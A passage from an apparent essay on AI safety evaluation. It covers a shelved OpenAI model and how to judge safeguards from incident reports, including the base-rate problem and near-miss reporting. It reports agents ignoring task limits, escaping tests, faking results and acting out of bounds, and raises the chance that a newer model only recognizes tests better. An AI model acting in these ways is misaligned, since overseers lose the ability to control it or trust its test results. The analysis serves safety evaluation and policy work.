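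OpenAI gave up a planned product after a test showed that the model did not meet the company's standard, so the visible safety measure was also a working control. This suggests that not all safety testing is for show, since a company facing strong competition would have little reason to give up a product just for appearances.

OpenAI may have had commercial reasons to make the same decision that safety favored. It was under investigation for the Hugging Face breach, and a second incident within months could have ruined its reputation. A model that ignores the limits of its task is also a poor product. A harder test of the process would be a model that customers loved and whose only fault was that it endangered other people.

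Jain explained the decision but may not have made it. It would be useful to know whether OpenAI's leaders accepted a recommendation to stop from the company's Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee had to overrule them, because the process is more dependable if the leaders accepted the recommendation.

GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. OpenAI may have fixed the problems by then, or the newer model may only be better at recognizing tests. Publishing both models' results on the same alignment tests would help outsiders judge, especially if an outside organization added tests that OpenAI had not used in training.

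### What inquiries cannot see

The important warning is easy to pick out after an accident, but on June 27, OpenAI's on-call staff did not know which of their alerts would matter. Suppose a team receives 300 serious alerts a year, and one of them precedes a breach. Pausing testing for four hours after every alert would take 1,200 hours. If responders can explain 90% of the alerts within 30 minutes, OpenAI's new rule would lead to 30 pauses, or only 120 hours. An inquiry into the breach would describe the one ignored alert and might not mention the other 299, which would make the staff look more careless than they were.

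Inquiries also study failures, so the Nimrod inquiry can show how a safety case misses a fatal hazard, but not how much more often aircraft with bad safety cases crash. Le Coze and Dupré quote the psychologist Nick Pidgeon's observation that the background conditions investigators find behind disasters would apply to any modern organization, "successful or not". Plenty of aircraft with tedious, outsourced safety cases have flown safely until retirement.

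The same problem makes good safeguards look bad. Suppose AI agents attempt 100 dangerous actions under each of two safeguards. The first stops 95 and the second stops none. Investigators then write 5 reports about the first and 100 about the second, and every report describes a safeguard that was in place and failed. A reader who doesn't know how many dangerous actions were attempted could conclude from the reports that both safeguards are worthless.

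METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped tests or faked results. These incidents show that the Hugging Face breach was not an isolated event, but nobody can calculate a rate or tell which company's controls work best without knowing how many times agents ran. AISI's report is more informative because it also counts the runs in which nothing went wrong. Mythos 5 acted out of bounds in 9 of 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. Both were tested under the same conditions, which were very different from ordinary use.

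Prevented accidents seldom produce a report. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 was one of the year's most valuable safety measures if the model would have caused a disaster, but it was expensive and prevented little if the model would have caused only minor problems. Incident databases will not record either outcome. Aviation partly solves this problem by collecting reports of near misses, and AI developers could do the same for stopped tests, delayed releases and false alarms.
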